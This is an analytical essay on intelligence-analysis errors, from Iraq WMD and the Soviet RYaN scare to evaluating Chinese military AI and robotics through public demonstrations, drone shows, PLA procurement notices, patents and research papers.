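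If a laboratory would have counted as evidence of a weapons programme and an empty building counted as evidence of a hidden one, the search could not test whether a programme existed. The CIA's nuclear analysts had effectively reversed the burden of proof. They told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

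Deception happens, so an analyst cannot simply rule it out. But a claim of deception needs its own support, such as an intercepted order to build the wall or images of workers taking it down. Without such support, the analyst has only explained why there is no evidence.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its weapons stocks in the early 1990s. Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions lifted, but he also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. His scientists could not account for some of the missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and were afraid to tell him. He also worried that inspections would help the Americans find and kill him.

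American analysts found it hard to imagine any of this because they assumed that Saddam's government reasoned as their own would, which is called mirror-imaging. They thought a ruler who risked invasion by obstructing inspectors must have something to hide. Jervis thinks Saddam's policy was self-defeating and hard to understand even in retrospect, so knowing more about Iraq might not have been enough to predict it.

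The chemical judgement also suffered from what the commission called layering, which means building one judgement on another without carrying the earlier doubts forward. In spring 2002, satellites photographed trucks moving goods at Iraqi ammunition depots. Analysts assumed the goods were chemical weapons, then concluded that Iraq had added much of its supposed stockpile of up to 500 tonnes within the last year. A later review found the trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. An analyst who is 70 percent sure of one step, and 70 percent sure of the next if the first is right, should be only about half sure that both are right.

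The analysts saw more trucks at suspected weapons sites partly because they had more satellite images, so some of the apparent increase in activity may not have been real. The number of images of these sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how much coverage had grown.

Analysts also layered judgments about one type of weapon on judgments about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

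### Wrong but not unreasonable

Jervis accepts that the analysts made serious mistakes, but doubts that better work would have led them to the truth. Saddam had used chemical weapons and had hidden programmes from inspectors. He still had money and skilled engineers, and he had no obvious reason to obstruct the UN other than to hide weapons. Jervis therefore argues that careful analysts should also have concluded that Iraq probably had banned weapons, but with much less certainty. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction.

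He also suspects the official inquiries judged the methods by the result. He thinks nobody would have written the same reports about the same reasoning if troops had found the weapons. He does not think political pressure explains the error either, since countries that opposed the war believed much the same thing, and American analysts resisted strong pressure to say Iraq was working with al-Qaeda.

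A critic replied in The New York Review of Books that Russia, France, Canada and Germany had not shared the American view, and that Germany had gone out of its way to warn the CIA about Curveball. The WMD Commission, like Jervis, found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But it thought they "could and should have come much closer" to the truth, and should have been more open about how little they knew.

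Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry found a related problem in how British intelligence expressed doubt. As Jervis recounts, ministers and officials thought "likely" and "probable" meant slightly different things, while the people writing the assessments used them interchangeably. Britain had five human sources on Iraq's weapons, none of whom claimed first-hand knowledge. The later Chilcot inquiry, quoted in War on the Rocks, concluded that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

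Jervis is most persuasive about the general suspicion that Iraq had kept something, and less so about the nuclear programme, because anyone who asked could get the rocket's dimensions. The State Department's intelligence bureau had seen much of the same evidence and judged that it showed at most a limited effort to rebuild the programme.

His defence is also weaker for the months just before the war. UN inspectors returned in late 2002, found no trace of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and saw Iraqis using the aluminium tubes in rockets. Neither the American nor the British agencies reassessed their conclusions, which the Butler inquiry thought "odd". The inspectors had not visited every suspected site, so their results were not conclusive, but they were the best new evidence anyone had. Jervis suspects that analysts had realised the war would happen anyway and stopped looking closely.

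### Operation RYaN

The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about a nuclear attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced an operation to detect preparations for a surprise Western strike. Its name, RYaN, is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive's *Soviet Side 1983 War Scare* (2018) includes the text of his speeches and documents that support the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain.

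The operation relied on a checklist. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London office a telegram with a permanent assignment to look for signs of an attack and instructions on what to report. Unredacted (2014), the archive's blog, calls this telegram the fullest account of the operation. The Nuclear Museum quotes Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington, who later recalled peeking into windows, counting cars and inventing facts.

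A lit window at a defence ministry late at night is a poor sign of war. Officials may be planning an attack, but they may also be finishing a budget, and on most nights cleaners are in the offices. The sign would be useful only if the KGB knew how often windows were lit in ordinary weeks, and if its officers took equal care to report when they were dark.

The Soviet leadership also had a computer program, created in 1979, that estimated the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. Warrior Maven's *1983 American Provocations Drove the World Closer to Nuclear War* describes the program based on a 1990 report by a US presidential advisory board. Such a program can add up indicators consistently, but it cannot identify which ones an officer made up to satisfy headquarters.

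A checklist can therefore increase the fear that produced it, even if the enemy's behavior hasn't changed. Leaders worry about an attack and order their officers to find signs of one. The officers learn that headquarters wants signs, so they send some. The additional reports seem to justify the worry, so headquarters asks for more.

The CIA took a similar risk in early 2002, when it told its officers around the world to look for information on Iraq's weapons. Jervis notes that people asked to look for something are more likely to find it, whether or not it is there. During the Second World War, British intelligence avoided this by asking its agents about a suspected German weapon without revealing what it expected them to find.

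In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. Soviet intelligence offices abroad received orders to look for signs of one during the exercise. There were bound to be some, because a realistic exercise is supposed to resemble preparation for war.

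It is hard to say how much the checklist added to Soviet fear, because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany and had announced a plan for missile defences, which would have worried Moscow anyway. Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, judged that the fear was probably genuine and not just propaganda. Another article in the agency's journal called it exaggerated but "scarcely insane", as the National Security Archive reports. Historians still disagree about whether Western actions justified it, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

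### The renunciation that Moscow did not believe

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a University of Maryland publication. Soviet officials believed that the Americans were secretly continuing the programme.

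The Americans were partly responsible for this, because US intelligence had been feeding Moscow false stories about a hidden programme, including through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general working for the United States. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think these stories may have encouraged Soviet work on germ weapons. They argue that, at the very least, Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

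Mirror-imaging probably made the stories easier to believe. The Soviet government would soon sign a ban on biological weapons and hide its own programme behind a medicine company, so it had little reason to think that a renamed American laboratory had also changed its work. A weapons laboratory that really has been converted can look much the same from outside as one where the conversion is fake, because their staff, buildings and equipment may be identical, at least for a while.

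The Soviet programme existed long before 1969 and had other causes, so disbelief cannot explain all of it. But a false alarm in Moscow seems to have helped expand a real weapons programme, which Western governments largely missed.

### The same errors in judging AI

The fact that a product could have a military use is even weaker evidence of weapons work for AI than it was for aluminium tubes. Nearly any good image classifier or language model could be useful to an army, so showing that one works for a military task is little evidence of why a company built it. An analyst who tested the imaginary livestock laboratory's software on pictures of tanks and found that it worked would be in the same position as the contractors who built Curveball's laboratory.

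Fifty online articles about an armed robot dog may all come from one video, and translation or a new headline can make them look independent. Better search tools create the problem the satellite analysts had. If a research group doubles the number of Chinese websites it monitors, it will probably find more military AI even if nothing in China has changed.

A checklist for the livestock laboratory should therefore include evidence of civilian work, such as farmers who pay for the results and records of how often the software miscounts cows. Investigators should report when they look for a suspicious item and do not find it. Before visiting, they should also write down what would persuade them that the laboratory counts cattle, because a visit will not help if they cannot think of anything that would.

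## What a public demonstration can and cannot show

Most analysts never get inside the laboratory and have only a video of a robot or a light show, filmed from angles the organisers chose. To conclude from the video that an army is developing a weapon, an analyst has to take five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | What to ask | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What did the machine actually do? | Uncut footage, a referee's measurements |
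| Control | Did it decide for itself, follow a script or have a human operator? | The event's rules, or a change of task that nobody announced |
| Venue | Would it work anywhere else? | Trials in rain, rubble or darkness, without the organisers' network |
| Military task | Would the ability help an army do something it needs to do? | Figures for load, range and endurance, compared with the task |
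| Programme | Is anyone adapting it for an army? | Contracts, military trials, statements from the developer |

Public arguments often jump from the top of this table to the bottom, for example from a televised robot fight to the claim that infantry will become obsolete. Footage can be good evidence of how a robot performed, but it rarely shows who signed a contract.

### Running, boxing and tightening screws

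*Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that 2,056 robots from 666 teams took part in the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026. The robot Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Tiangong's best time of 21.50 seconds at the first Games a year earlier. The standing high jump record rose from 0.96 metres to 3.40 metres. Most of these details come from Chinese state media, but AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) also reported the sprint record, so the performance itself is not in much doubt.

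The robot sprinters ran without human operators, a change the Beijing government (2026) had announced in April. Robots had to complete every sporting event autonomously except the 100- and 400-metre obstacle races, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). The Games also had 21 practical events, such as restocking shelves and charging cars. Teams could use remote control in these, but remote-controlled performances counted half as much as autonomous ones.

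At a half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing in April, organisers let remote-controlled robots compete but multiplied their times by 1.2. The winning robot navigated autonomously and took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, so a remote-controlled robot would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to beat it. Li, Tao and Chen (2026) reported that more than 40 percent of the teams used autonomous navigation, up from almost none in 2025. A short clip of a robot running past would not show whether it was autonomous or remote-controlled.

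A robot that makes its own decisions may still depend heavily on the venue's network. Liu (2026) reports in *探营“冰丝带”*, for Xinhua, that China Unicom, a telecoms company, gave every robot at the Games its own network identity, kept the robots' traffic physically separate from the media's and held delays below 30 milliseconds. The company had 335 people working on this, 112 of them at the venue. Some robots probably needed the network more than others. Booster Robotics told Zhang and colleagues that its football robot had more computing power on board than last year's model, and took 100 milliseconds to go from seeing the goal to deciding where to shoot. Nobody at the Games was trying to jam the robots' signals, so the event did not show how they would perform under jamming.

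A contest is a harder test of a robot than a stage performance. Hong Liu, a researcher at Fudan University, wrote in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* (2026) that the humanoids in China's 2026 Spring Festival television gala had become much more stable, but that an engineering gap remained because a stage is a controlled environment. CCTV News' *机器人运动会不只是科技秀* (2026) quotes another Chinese researcher, who argued that a team cannot hide its problems in a contest, such as a robot that falls over and cannot get up.

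In the 4×100-metre relay, only one team completed the race and reached the final, which it won in 4 minutes and 11 seconds. A single robot had run 400 metres in 38 seconds, so sharing the distance among four robots took more than six times as long. A team member said that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges, because large robots could easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide. Robots clearing a building would have to coordinate with one another and with frightened soldiers, in corridors that had not been measured beforehand.

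Robophilosophy's *The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) describes the sports as primarily spectacle and the practical events as tests of whether the machines can work. The practical events are probably also more useful to a military analyst. A LinkerBot robot installed 18 screws in five minutes with no human help. In the household event, robots had to respond to new instructions and then resume the task they had left, and a fully autonomous run took more than 20 minutes. An army repair depot could use these abilities sooner than an infantry unit could use a robot's ability to sprint.

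### From the Games to the PLA

Baptista reports that two days after the Games ended, the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, urged researchers to speed up the transfer of new technology from laboratories to military training grounds for robotic "combatants". This suggests that somebody in the PLA wants the transfer and thinks it is going too slowly, but it does not suggest that the Games were a military event in disguise.

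The newspaper had been interested in humanoids for some time. In July 2025 it discussed how a robot might receive permission to fire at a living target once a human had verified the target. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into 'intelligent warfare'* reports that another of the newspaper's commentaries described the combat advantages of humanoids and referred to civilian breakthroughs.

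The more than 100 records Reuters reviewed are better evidence than newspaper commentary, because some of them involve research and money. They include the August 2025 paper from the National University of Defense Technology on six robots helping troops clear a building. The Games could not show whether any robot would be ready for such a mission, because the competitors ran on a flat track with a dedicated network and no enemy fire.

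The same university held a robot competition in June 2025 that included "infiltration behind enemy lines", in which robots had to enter an area, map it and locate targets. A rescue robot looking for earthquake victims would do much the same, and the Games included emergency response events. The university's explanation that the competition would help humanoids "move toward the battlefield" is better evidence of a military purpose.

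The PLA also issued a tender for a humanoid in May 2025, though Reuters could not determine whether anybody had won it. In June 2026, the PLA set aside roughly $300,000 for a system to gather and label sensor data for humanoids, including details of the ground they could cross. The organisers of the Games publicly released more than 2,500 hours of data from training and competition. Engineers from the PLA or the US Army could download it without the knowledge of the teams that produced it.

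Norinco, a state-owned arms company, offers a full-size humanoid robot called Fuxi, which it described in material published in August 2026 as capable of sentry duty and reconnaissance. Many experts consider autonomous decision-making the hardest problem in the field, but a human operator can control Fuxi from a distance, so the robot does not have to make every decision itself. Remote control earned only half marks at the Games, but it may be good enough for an army as long as the radio link holds.

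Reuters found no armed humanoid in an operational unit, but it relied on records it could obtain and could have missed a small secret trial more easily than a large deployment. Cost may also help explain why it found none. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, said that robots with wheels, tracks or four legs would generally be cheaper for simple scouting and supply missions. *Humanoid Robots* (2024), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, mentioned tests of robot dogs with rifles on their backs.

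The US Army is looking for military humanoids just as openly. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) announced up to $490,000 in prizes for prototypes that could work alongside soldiers. The Army invited foreign as well as American companies, and wanted commercial technology that it could scale up. Ten finalists were due to demonstrate live prototypes in the third quarter of 2026, according to AviationPros' *U.S. Army xTech Humanoid Competition Announces Hydroplane as Finalist* (2026). NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9* advertised a related meeting in Virginia that September, with a demonstration range. A foreign analyst who saw only a finalist's promotional video might take it for any other robot company's, but the military purpose is obvious from the Army's announcement.

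### The slow robot with the military job

The World Robot Conference opened in Beijing on 19 August and overlapped with the Games. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, exhibited a humanoid robot there called Fengxing-001. According to Feng (2026), in *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications*, AVIC staff said the company was developing the robot to help build aircraft, load missiles onto them and fly them. Two or three robots could supposedly do a loading job that normally takes four to six people.

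Fengxing-001 was the more worrying of the two robots, although it jogs at only 3 kilometres an hour and Tiangong Ultra averaged nearly 42 in its record sprint. Ranking them by how alarming they looked would have put Tiangong Ultra first.

AVIC's statements are strong evidence of the robot's purpose, but weaker evidence of what it can do. By AVIC's figures, it can handle up to 15 kilograms, so three robots could manage 45 together. A Sidewinder, one of the lighter American air-to-air missiles, weighs about 85 kilograms, so the robots would need lifting equipment or much more strength to lift one. The robot's piloting is also at an early stage, since it has completed trials only in simulation.

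AVIC did not hide its military project. Its staff explained the missile loading to a state newspaper at a trade fair, so an analyst who wrote it up as a discovery of secret work would be wrong.

### What a light show tests

A company that puts on a drone light show works out nearly everything in advance. Software gives each drone a flight path and a timed lighting plan, and the drones take off in order, form the first picture and move on to the next. *Holodeck* (2021), a paper on displays made of tiny drones, explains that one central program can make these plans before the show because it has complete information about the field, the pictures, the obstacles and the drones. If a bird flies into the display, a different program has to work out new paths during the flight.

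According to Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?*, a ground station sends each drone its instructions by radio, and pilots monitor the flight. The drones cannot fly in rain or high winds. Outdoor drones find their positions by GPS, as *SwarMer* (2023) notes. The whole system relies on the flight plan. When operators lost control of a Christmas show in Orlando, American investigators traced the problem to a missing flight path file, according to FOX 35's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control of Orlando Christmas drone show* (2025).

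Drones in a true swarm coordinate among themselves during the flight, which is much harder to do with large numbers. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023) reports that displays had flown more than 5,000 drones without doing anything in real time to avoid conflicting flight paths, while the largest decentralised flight its researchers knew of had 52. Those figures are now old. A small swarm can be more useful in war than a huge display. Ukrainian forces have used small groups of armed drones that, once a person has set the target, decide among themselves which will attack first.

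On 3 February 2026, the Chinese company EHang flew 22,580 drones over the city of Hefei from a single computer, and only about 25 failed to take off, according to DroneXL (2026). This is good evidence that EHang can build and prepare many working drones, an ability that could be useful to any army. DroneXL also says that controlling so many drones from one computer has military implications. That may be true, but an enemy might be able to stop the whole fleet by jamming or destroying one part of the system. *SwarMer* identifies a similar weakness in indoor systems, where cameras track the drones and one computer broadcasts to all of them.

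Descriptions of drone shows can also make the drones sound more autonomous than they are. Oddity Central's *Chinese Companny Sets New World Record with Over 22,000 Drones Flying* (2026) credited EHang's flight to AI-powered "swarm intelligence". Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* describes a show of 33,615 drones in Sichuan in May 2026 as "distributed control" of "a single swarm". DroneXL explains that in light shows, distributed control usually means that several computers each run part of the fleet, not that the drones make decisions.

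Guinness also mentions SLAM, software that lets a machine map its surroundings and work out where it is. Drones that relied on SLAM might need satellite navigation less, which would interest an army, but the record does not establish that these drones relied on it.

Before concluding that a light show fleet could also operate as a military swarm, an observer would want to see most of the following:

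- Somebody outside the team names a new area to search after take-off, and the drones divide it among themselves.
- Somebody switches off a tenth of the drones at random, and the others take over their jobs without new instructions from the ground.
- The drones avoid obstacles that were not in the plan.
- They find objects with their own sensors instead of flying to coordinates that an operator gave them.
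- They keep working when somebody jams satellite navigation and cuts the link to the control station.
- They can repeat all this in bad weather and much further away than the other side of a park.

A public drone show is unlikely to include the most useful test, which is jamming the drones' navigation, because doing that to thousands of drones above a crowd would be dangerous.

A fleet that passed every test might still be civilian. *EGO-Swarm* (2020) is open academic work on drones that find their way through cluttered surroundings without central control. Light show companies also have reasons to want drones that react to events. *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows* (2026) covers how the remaining drones should respond when several fail, and includes a method for predicting where a falling drone will go.

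A fleet that cannot swarm can still be dangerous. The drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria had lawnmower engines and followed fixed GPS coordinates, according to Air & Space's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?*. They could not cooperate or change course, but a drone on a fixed path can hit a building. Light show drones could in principle do the same if they could carry explosives far enough, but a light show would not reveal their range or payload.

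### Demonstrations staged to impress

Some demonstrations mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting a military capability that does not exist. The PLA's AI-generated montage of robots overrunning Taiwan is an extreme case. Demonstrations with real machines can also give a false impression. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that the drones in an Indian military "swarm" demonstration did not interact with one another, so they were not a true swarm.

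At an event for army cadets in Nanjing, the PLA showed a robot that copied the movements of a person wearing a motion-sensing device. Although the person was directing the robot, NextGenDefense introduced its article by asking whether robots had "moved beyond doing only what they are told in code". If someone cropped the person out of the video, the robot would appear to be fighting by itself. The article's main picture showed rows of humanoids from the company UBTech, not the PLA. The caption called it a "representative image", but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the PLA had a fleet of humanoids.

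Developers can exaggerate a robot's ability just by choosing which attempt to publish. Suppose a robot can climb through a window one time in ten. If its makers film 30 independent attempts, they have about a 96 percent chance of getting at least one success, and they can post only that one. Analysts should therefore prefer evidence from refereed contests, where failures are public, or at least ask how many attempts the team made.

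Armies may exaggerate their capabilities to deter an enemy, and companies may do so to attract investors. A rival that believes them can end up building the exaggerated capability itself, much as false stories about American biological weapons may have encouraged the Soviet programme. An analyst determined not to miss a hidden weapon is especially easy to fool, because an impressive fake looks like evidence that everyone else has overlooked.

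### Features that no audience needs

A demonstration is most useful for detecting military development when the machine has a feature that neither its audience nor any civilian customer would want, such as the bomb bay in the German airliner, which was fitted with seats. For a humanoid robot, the ability to load missiles is one such feature. Software that sorts people by their uniforms or legs that brace against a rifle's recoil might be others. A heat-sensing camera is a poor sign of military purpose because firefighters also want one, and power plants buy patrol robots.

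Cases are harder to judge when the proposed civilian customer seems a little unlikely. At the World Robot Conference, NEXWISE showed a robot dog that locks onto a designated target and fires a net from five to ten metres away. The company suggests using it at schools, hospitals and banks, and to help police catch suspects. Police might well buy one, so the net launcher does not establish that the work is military. An analyst could reasonably ask what else the mount can hold, and whether the company has tested it with anything heavier than a net.

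The main thing to watch in a light show drone is how it behaves when it loses contact with the ground. A show operator wants a lost drone to land or return, so one that flies on towards a distant point was probably designed for another job. Lights visible only through night-vision goggles also suggest another purpose, because a crowd couldn't see them. A release mechanism is weaker evidence, because some shows launch fireworks from drones.

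Hosford also points to Chinese work on anti-spoofing, which protects drones against false navigation signals. Armies need this protection, but a light show company might need it too, since someone with a transmitter could otherwise bring down the whole display.

A team hiding military work would presumably remove any gun mount before a public demonstration. An analyst who sees no military features in the demonstration has therefore learned very little about the version in the workshop. That version may still have the mount, and building it will certainly have required parts.

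## What procurement notices, patents and papers reveal

Large organisations usually order parts in writing, and the PLA publishes many of its purchase requests and contract awards online. Chinese companies also file patents, and military academics write papers. Analysing such publicly available material, known as open-source intelligence, lets an outsider learn a good deal about what an army is trying to build. The main weakness of this method is that the outsider sees only what somebody was willing to publish.

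### From notices to suppliers

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, explain how they built CSET's list of AI suppliers from many PLA notices. They first collected award notices, which name the winner of a contract. An analyst has to separate these from requests, in which the army describes what it wants and invites bids, or some projects will be counted twice. Saving a copy of each notice on the day it appears is also wise, because notices can vanish.

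The next step is to find the notices about AI. The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, reported in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) that the PLA's procurement website posts around 25,000 notices of all kinds every day. Nobody can read that many. McFaul and colleagues searched for a long list of Chinese AI terms, then checked the project titles against a second list. Separately, they asked a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, whether each purchase met their definition of AI. They accepted the result if the keywords and the model agreed, and otherwise a person read the notice and decided.

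Some of the title keywords, such as "data", "server", "analysis" and "experiment", are so broad that they could match the purchase of an ordinary office computer. The definition is also broad, covering data collection and any hardware that may run AI, but it excludes medical systems. The total therefore includes purchases that might support AI as well as purchases of AI itself.

People also need to check cases where the keywords and the model agree, because both can make the same mistake. A title containing "server" would pass the keyword test, and the model might classify the notice as AI-related because servers can run AI. They also need to check rejected notices. If the filters reject 100,000 notices and an analyst reads 500 of them and finds five that concern AI, the filters have probably missed about 1,000.

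The way people check a language model's findings affects the result. Civilian officials in the Chinese city of Hefei use a language model to look for problems in tender documents. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that experts reviewed 657 projects and unanimously accepted the model's findings in 91.17 percent of them, leaving about 58 where they did not. That rate may overstate the model's accuracy, because the experts could see its conclusions as they reviewed them. An analyst can test a model more fairly by classifying the sample before looking at the model's answers.

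The next step is to identify the winning companies and their owners. A single company may use several English names, and its subsidiaries may bid under their own. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent company, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. They relied mainly on what companies disclosed about their owners, which can be misleading. iFlytek Digital, the private firm with the most contracts, won 20. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech recognition company that has been under American export restrictions since 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in the firm, but the new owners were iFlytek executives.

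McFaul and colleagues say that many firms reporting no state ownership almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state, so the category is wider than "private company" suggests. Lists of company names also go out of date. Sun (2026) points out in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* that the owner of a small company can close it after foreign sanctions and register a new one with the same staff.

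Officials in Hefei use a model to catch bidders who secretly cooperate. In one sewer project, it found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typing errors in two supposedly independent bids. Foreign analysts rarely see whole bids, but it might help them to look for shared mistakes in brochures and patent applications.

In the last step, the analyst links each firm to its products, patents and co-authors. This is often the only way to work out what a contract was for, because PLA notices omit sensitive details and refer to "a certain type" of drone or system. For example, the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering won $5.1 million for a vaguely described "big data" information system. Its website advertises products that combine data and assist with military decisions, which suggests the PLA was buying a system of this kind.

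These links get weaker as the chain gets longer. A firm's engineer may have written a paper with a professor whose former student now works at a missile institute, even if the firm has nothing to do with missiles. American courts have considered whether ties like these justify blacklisting a company.

### What each record can establish

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
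| Request for bids | A military unit wanted something and could describe it | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Award notice | A named supplier won the contract | Whether the supplier delivered, and whether the product worked |
| Patent application | Somebody had an idea and wanted legal rights to it | Whether anyone built it |
| Research paper | Researchers studied a problem and reported a result | Whether the result holds outside their tests, and whether an army wants it |
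| Company brochure | The company wants customers to believe a claim | Whether the claim is true |

None of these records shows that soldiers are using a system. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese military AI records for an investigation published in October 2025 but could not determine whether anyone had supplied the dogs. It later had the same problem with humanoid robots.

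An award is better evidence than a request, but a supplier can still fail to deliver. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees, had clearance for classified projects and had won one of the PLA's largest contracts involving DeepSeek's AI models. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents. Sun takes this as evidence that the number of contracts is a poor measure of capability. The ban does not establish that the company's earlier systems failed, but an analyst who had counted its contracts as proof of progress would have reason to re-examine that conclusion.

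Evidence that a military uses a system usually has to come from outside the paperwork. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, won six contracts in the CSET data, but the evidence that the PLA uses its TB-001 combat drone comes from the PLA Rocket Force's reconnaissance flights around Japan and Taiwan. An analyst who has only paperwork can look for later purchases. An army that orders spare parts, repairs and training for a system three years after the first contract is probably using it.

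### Two years of contract awards

Of the 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 in the CSET data, only 2,090 included a value, and those values totaled $535.5 million. China's annual military budget is several hundred billion dollars.

In the CSET data, nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners, 243 of 338, reported no state ownership, but these firms won only about a quarter of the money that went to repeat winners. They received $100.8 million in contracts with published values, compared with $242.9 million for state-owned enterprises, whose average contract was more than four times as large. Sun writes that private firms are "doing most of the delivering" in Chinese military AI. That may be true of contracts involving DeepSeek, but firms without declared state ownership didn't win most of the money that went to repeat winners in the CSET data.

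The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues give this increase as 16 percent, but it is 20 percent. They left out the first four months of each year because a set of notices from early 2023 was missing. The total value of the contracts rose by 12.5 percent.

They conclude that the PLA bought significantly more AI. That is a natural reading, but the PLA could also have published a larger share of its contracts. Officers whose leaders wanted more AI might also have started putting "intelligent" in the titles of projects they would have bought anyway. An analyst could test for this relabeling by reading a sample of contracts from each year and checking whether the products had changed as much as the titles.

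For anyone checking a partner or customer, the most useful finding is that many of the universities that won contracts had not been rated high risk. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their work will benefit the military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, it had rated 14 as medium or low risk and had not listed another eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was not listed, won three, including one for prototype hardware to help swarms navigate.

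A foreign university that relied on the ratings would have missed this work. The contracts give a foreign partner specific questions to ask, such as which department won the contract and whether it shares equipment or students with the joint project. They do not show that everyone at either university works for the PLA, and most staff have probably never heard of the projects.

### Nine thousand requests

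In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published over the same two years. They used the same filters, had a language model translate the documents, and read many of them by hand. Their report focuses on command, intelligence, targeting, communications and cyber operations.

Some requests were very specific. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of fake video, audio and images, from sources in at least ten languages, in which users could replace people's faces. Several concerned detecting submarines, an area where the United States has a strong advantage.

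But most budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to finish. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. They think the PLA was mostly experimenting and had low expectations of any single project. The requests don't show which experiments worked, so a long list of them is better evidence of broad interest than of capability.

Translation can make a request sound more aggressive than it is. The Chinese word *mubiao* can mean a target or just an object that a sensor is looking for. CSET's keyword list has it as "object" in "object detection" and as "target" in "target recognition". Probasco and colleagues warn that some requests for "target detection" in space may be about watching satellites rather than attacking them.

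Even when the buyer is an army, the purpose can be unclear. The PLA asked for help predicting tides, currents and fog, which fishing fleets would also find useful. Probasco and colleagues assumed that maritime requests had a military or security purpose because the PLA had made them. That assumption is sensible for deciding whether work is for the military, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that fog forecasting is a weapons programme.

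### DeepSeek in the tenders

In October 2025 Jamestown reported that the PLA had sought tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months. Reuters found a dozen such tenders from 2025, and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival family of models. The two findings were not fully independent, because Jamestown had given Reuters its report before publication. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

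Reuters also said it could not establish whether all the products in the records had been built, or confirm a Jamestown researcher's claim that the PLA was using more contractors who said they relied only on Chinese hardware. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this either, and the comparison does not show whether the assessments were any good.

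Patent applications give some evidence of which chips Chinese defence researchers use. Reuters found 35 applications in which academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven defence-linked universities mentioned using Nvidia's A100, which the US government banned companies from selling to China in 2022. Another 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. An engineer who describes training a model on an A100 presumably had access to one. The applications do not show whether the universities bought the chips before the ban, smuggled them in later or rented time on someone else's.

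Military researchers disagree about DeepSeek. Jamestown cites papers from the National University of Defense Technology that praise its low computing needs and recommend it for electronic warfare. But researchers at an army artillery academy thought that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small unmanned vehicles, and that the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Such criticism is useful because military researchers have little reason to invent faults in a technology that their leaders favour. It also suggests that in 2025 the PLA was still deciding what to do with the models.

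Retelling has made the evidence sound stronger. Jamestown counted dozens of documents that named DeepSeek, and Reuters reported that Jamestown's researcher had read several hundred tenders in all. Five months later, Sun wrote that Jamestown had examined "hundreds of DeepSeek-specific procurement tenders". Sun also wrote that the Xi'an researchers had "demonstrated the potential" of private firms' fast work, but did not mention that Reuters could not verify their result.

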